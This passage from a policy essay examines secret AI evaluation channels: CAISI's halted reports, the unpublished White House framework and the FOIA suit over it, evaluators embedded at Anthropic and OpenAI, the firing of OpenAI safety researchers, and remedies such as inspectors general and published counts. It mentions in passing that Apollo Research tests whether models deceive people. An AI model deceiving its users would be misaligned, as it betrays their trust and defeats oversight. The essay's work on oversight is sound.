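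The trials used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model. Running a cyber range would be harder still, because the enclave would have to contain a whole simulated network and let the model work in it for hours. For now the method suits lists of questions better than tests in which a model attacks a network like Zero Energy.

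Google received no transcripts, so another drawback of the secrecy was that its engineers could not learn from the test which dangerous answers to prevent. A tester that finds a serious weakness has to describe it to the developer separately, much as an agency summarises a classified result.

Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle now, not computing power. A standing agreement would spread that work over many tests. Developers A and B could then run both new models on both secret tests without seeing each other's questions or weights, and they would no longer need an anchor.

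EleutherAI describes a trial in which an outside evaluator practised on imitation data and then used the same software, PySyft, to analyse a model's private training data. The trial concerned harmful material, but a similar search could check whether a secret test's questions had leaked into the training data.

### When pass or fail is enough

Reporting only a pass or fail is enough when one tester applies one threshold it set in advance and the recipient has a single decision to make. For example, an official deciding whether a model needs stronger security before release may not need the exact score.

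The score also has to be far enough from the threshold for the tester to tell which side the model is on. Suppose the threshold on A's test is 50%. A's model, at 62% with a margin of error of about 7 points, is above it, and the anchor, at 40%, is below. A model at 52% could be on either side, so the tester needs a third answer besides "above" and "below". OpenAI gave one when it wrote of early results for Astra that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The developer can take precautions based on that answer while testing continues.

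A pass from one tester isn't necessarily equivalent to a pass from another. Based on the anchor's results, 50% on A's test corresponds to about 62% on B's, with a 95% range of 51% to 71%. B's model scored 71% on B's test, so it would probably pass A's, but one anchor is too little evidence to be sure. If the decision matters, B should let A's tester run the model, or both should use the same custodian.

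Anyone who wants to see how fast models are improving still needs the scores. A pass/fail report would have shown that both Astra models passed Zero Energy, but not that the newer one did it faster and more cheaply.

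## Checking a channel that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a secret channel has stopped working, because they see neither the warnings nor what recipients do with them. The insiders who can tell have usually promised not to talk. Most failures still leave a trace, though each trace can also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | How it happens | Trace | Innocent explanation |
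|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored findings | An agency files a warning and nobody acts on it | The same weakness turns up in a later model or a real attack | Engineers tried to fix it and failed |
| Favouritism | Officials review one company's models faster or clear more of its customers | Rivals with similar models wait longer, or learn the rules later | The favoured company applied earlier |
| Hidden embarrassment | Someone withholds a mistake and calls it dangerous | The reason for secrecy changes, and even harmless parts stay secret | New intelligence changed the risk |
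| Silenced staff | Employees see a colleague punished for raising a problem | Staff stop approaching evaluators, or go to the press | They have fewer problems to report |

Secrecy that hides embarrassment is the hardest for outsiders to recognise, because officials refuse to show the document whether or not their reasons are honest. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in the crash. The Air Force had argued that the report would reveal secret equipment, and the justices ruled without reading it. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

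### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI could apparently still test models and work with other agencies.

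The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It also described a disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between agencies may therefore explain the halt as well as security concerns do.

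A temporary halt made some sense. If CAISI had kept publishing scores while the NSA was setting a classified threshold, readers might have worked out roughly where the threshold lay. But nobody appears to have announced an end date, and in September a White House official still described the implementation as ongoing.

Senator Ted Budd objected mildly on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes the full text. Budd supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign adversaries might steal American technology. He asked only that the two agencies work together and that CAISI publish "to the extent possible",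 which would have left room to withhold dangerous details. NIST has released draft guidance on how to measure uplift, but CAISI's evaluations were still not appearing in November, so outsiders can read about some of the government's methods but not its results.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the government had finished the executive order's voluntary framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The officials did not plan to publish the framework.

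Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies without an invitation did not know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" with early access to models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy. They had reason to worry, because three of their largest competitors had helped shape rules that the smaller labs could not read. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

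Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public would not know if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities. Axios later reported that the final framework has no process for telling the public about incidents. Semafor reported that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*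 (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the free-market R Street Institute.

Officials have given several reasons for their approach. In June the White House said the order would help secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defences. It also said that overseeing all new models would chill free speech and innovation, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. On 4 August, the day of the company briefings, Cairncross said that defenders need the technology quickly and at scale, but that there are "specific security concerns" to which the industry is also sensitive, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He wanted a flexible structure in which government and industry share information and adapt after a breach. He argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete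 within 48 hours.

These are good reasons to withhold parts of the framework. A developer who knows the threshold could keep a model just below it, and thieves could use a list of trusted partners to decide where to look for the strongest models. Cairncross's point about speed is an argument against rigid rules, but officials can publish flexible rules and revise them. An attacker seems less likely to benefit from learning how a company applies, how long officials take or how a developer can challenge a decision.

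The White House official was blunter on 3 August, saying that even if something is unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark implied that at least some of the framework was unclassified, which became important when the government had to defend the framework's secrecy in court.

### What the lawsuit produced

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Ten days later, Cairncross's office replied that limited resources would delay its answer, according to the group's lawyer El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*. The group sued on 1 September. The defendants are Cairncross's office, the OSTP, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules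 for AI model release*. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order a complete search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month.

OSTP responded quickly with 132 pages. The writer and AI critic Gary Marcus received a copy and found almost everything blacked out except a few names, including Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-September the two sides narrowed the request to four subjects: the framework itself, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle.

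On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* points out that the government did so despite an agreement reached in September. The fullest description is in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site that read the government's letter and its Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each withheld record and justifies withholding it.

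| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds | What the description reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, and privileged internal communications | The rules fit in a short document |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal communications | For the legal authority, officials could point only to a draft |
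| 27 emails and a letter to AI labs, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same Act, and confidential business information | The government told labs which partners had clearance for early access |

The index contains no record described as Gold Eagle's terms. Officials may never have written any, or the search may have missed them.

The emails to the labs are relevant to an earlier dispute. In July a White House official denied that the government gives "approvals for AI releases". If Bot Mutiny describes the emails correctly, officials were already telling companies which partners could use a model before release. The first email also came five weeks before the framework was finished. Clearing early users is not quite the same as approving a release, but the practical effect might be similar for a developer waiting for its customers' names to appear on the list.

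The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that it had derived the partner names from confidential customer lists. It also claimed that it could not separate out any harmless passages.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken carelessly, the framework may contain a classified passage, such as the threshold, or officials may have classified the document later. American rules allow classification after a records request, but only with a senior official's personal involvement. A judge could ask who classified the document, when, and whether the company staff who attended the August briefing held clearances.

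The other grounds look weak for the framework but strong for parts of the emails. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act mainly protects technical information companies give the government, not rules the government writes. The privilege for internal deliberations normally covers advice given before a decision, so it fits the draft order better than a finished framework. The privilege for presidential communications may cover more.

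Judges often, but not always, defer to the government on secrecy. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California recently found no credible threat behind the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The judge concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The ruling shows that a court can reject a security claim about an AI company, but not that the framework hides anything improper.

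No court appears to have ruled on the 30 records by early December 2026, and the framework remains unpublished.

### Testing staff and the White House

CAISI has also lost some of its distance from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a 12 October report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run CAISI.

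On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The Associated Press also found that CAISI had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days in April, a successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

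Critics fear that officials could change or mute findings to please the AI industry. Supporters think that a testing centre closer to the president could gain influence and money. Either could be right, and it would be easier to tell if CAISI were still publishing evaluations. If a published evaluation described a model as dangerous and officials then allowed its release, readers could at least ask why. Without a published evaluation, people outside the government have almost no way to tell that a finding was softened.

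The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said the president had set up a new Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. It has not said how it will monitor the safety commitments that companies made in September's accord.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have given outsiders a regular place inside their companies. Anthropic described its terms on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire study how models work internally.

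| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | Each assessor works within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Delay | At least as long as Anthropic takes to check for redactions | OpenAI may request one |
| Veto | None | Assessors publish independently |

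Anthropic's terms look better for METR on paper. An employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to put in a contract, whereas an assessor with a fixed scope may have to ask before looking. The term "confidential information" is also broad and could cover almost everything inside an AI company. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, while OpenAI has divided its arrangement among four organisations with different skills.

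METR works inside both companies, so its reports on them can be compared. If the reports on one company contain many more redactions, or appear much longer after the work ends, that company's terms are the most likely reason. Each report should therefore show where the company removed information and what kind, and give the dates METR submitted and published the text.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners have government authority to demand documents and punish the bank, whereas Anthropic could presumably end METR's access. Examiners who work inside a bank can also grow too close to it. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. Rotating METR's staff every year or two would reduce that risk, though new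 staff would need time to learn how Anthropic works.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

Access to documents is of limited use if employees are afraid to explain them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

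OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

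The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher may have a duty to brief METR and still send a file in a way that company policy forbids. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether dismissal was fair. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar mistakes unrelated to safety.

OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later is some evidence that the company was not trying to shut METR out. But whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who hear that a colleague lost a job after talking to METR may decide to say less. California's whistleblower protection would be of limited help, because it covers reports to the authorities and within the company but does not name private evaluators.

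A developer can prevent much of this uncertainty with a written rule. The rule could let staff answer any question within the evaluator's scope without asking a manager, but require them to send documents through a system that records them. Someone who used the wrong route in good faith would get a warning first. The evaluator could interview staff without managers present and count how often staff approach it on their own initiative. A sharp fall in that count after a dismissal would suggest that staff had become afraid.

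### Remedies and their limits

An agency can publish an unclassified summary of a finding. An independent reader with a security clearance should compare the summary with the original and state publicly whether it is fair, because an agency that wants to hide a mistake will leave it out of the summary.

Members of Congress can play that role because they don't need a clearance to see classified information, although their staff do. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, while other committees oversee CAISI, so a finding that passes between the agencies may get two incomplete reviews. Legislators also struggle to act on what they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to discover how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not publicly explain what he meant. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked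 documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read an agency's files and interview its staff. They can test a channel by planting harmless but serious-looking findings in it and checking whether anyone responds. If an agency ignores one warning in five, an inspector who plants ten findings has an 89% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A few senior staff would need to know about the test to prevent a public alarm.

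The Commerce Department, the Treasury and the NSA all have inspectors general, but the Executive Office of the President, which contains Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices, has none. Moving CAISI's decisions there could leave them without an inspector general to review them. Inspectors general are also not fully secure in their jobs. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

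Time limits prevent secrecy from continuing merely because nobody has reviewed it. Under the main American order on classification, officials normally set a limit of ten years if they cannot name an earlier date or event for declassification. A jailbreak may lose its value within weeks, so a ten-year limit would mostly protect officials from criticism. A channel could instead set a review period for each kind of finding, such as six months for most capability findings. However, an official could renew the secrecy at every review unless someone else had to agree.

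Published counts reveal less than summaries but are harder to oppose on security grounds. The US government has a process for deciding whether to report software flaws it discovers to their makers or keep them for spying. Officials disclosed that they had reported 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many they had kept, so readers could not tell whether 39 was nearly all of them or a small share. A channel for AI findings should publish how many findings it received, how many led recipients to act, and how many remained open after 90 days. If the numbers are so small that they might identify a company, the operator can publish ranges, as American technology companies do for secret government requests for data.

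When these checks fail, employees need a lawful way to report problems that involve classified information. Staff and contractors of American intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress received it only after weeks of public pressure.

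CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so its staff would go to the Commerce Department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers. A developer's employee with a clearance may not know which route applies. The company should agree on the route with the agency in writing before anyone reads a classified result.

### Signs that a channel works

A working channel may lack one or two of these signs for good reasons. If most are missing, its operators should have to explain why.

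- Anyone can read the rules on how to join, who sees the material, how long a review takes and how to challenge a decision.
- The operator publishes yearly counts of findings received, acted on and still open after 90 days.
- Software makers, hospitals or other defenders can point to repairs they made because of a warning.
- Some of the published findings embarrass the operator or a company close to it.
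- Developers with similar models learn of rule changes on the same day and wait about as long for a review.
- Officials give the same reason for secrecy in court as they gave in public.
- Every secret finding has a review date, and some old findings have come out on time.
- Evaluators' reports contain criticism, mark each redaction and show how long the company held the text.
- Employees approach evaluators without being asked, and those who do still work at the company a year later.
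- An inspector or legislator outside the channel has read its log within the past year and confirms this publicly.
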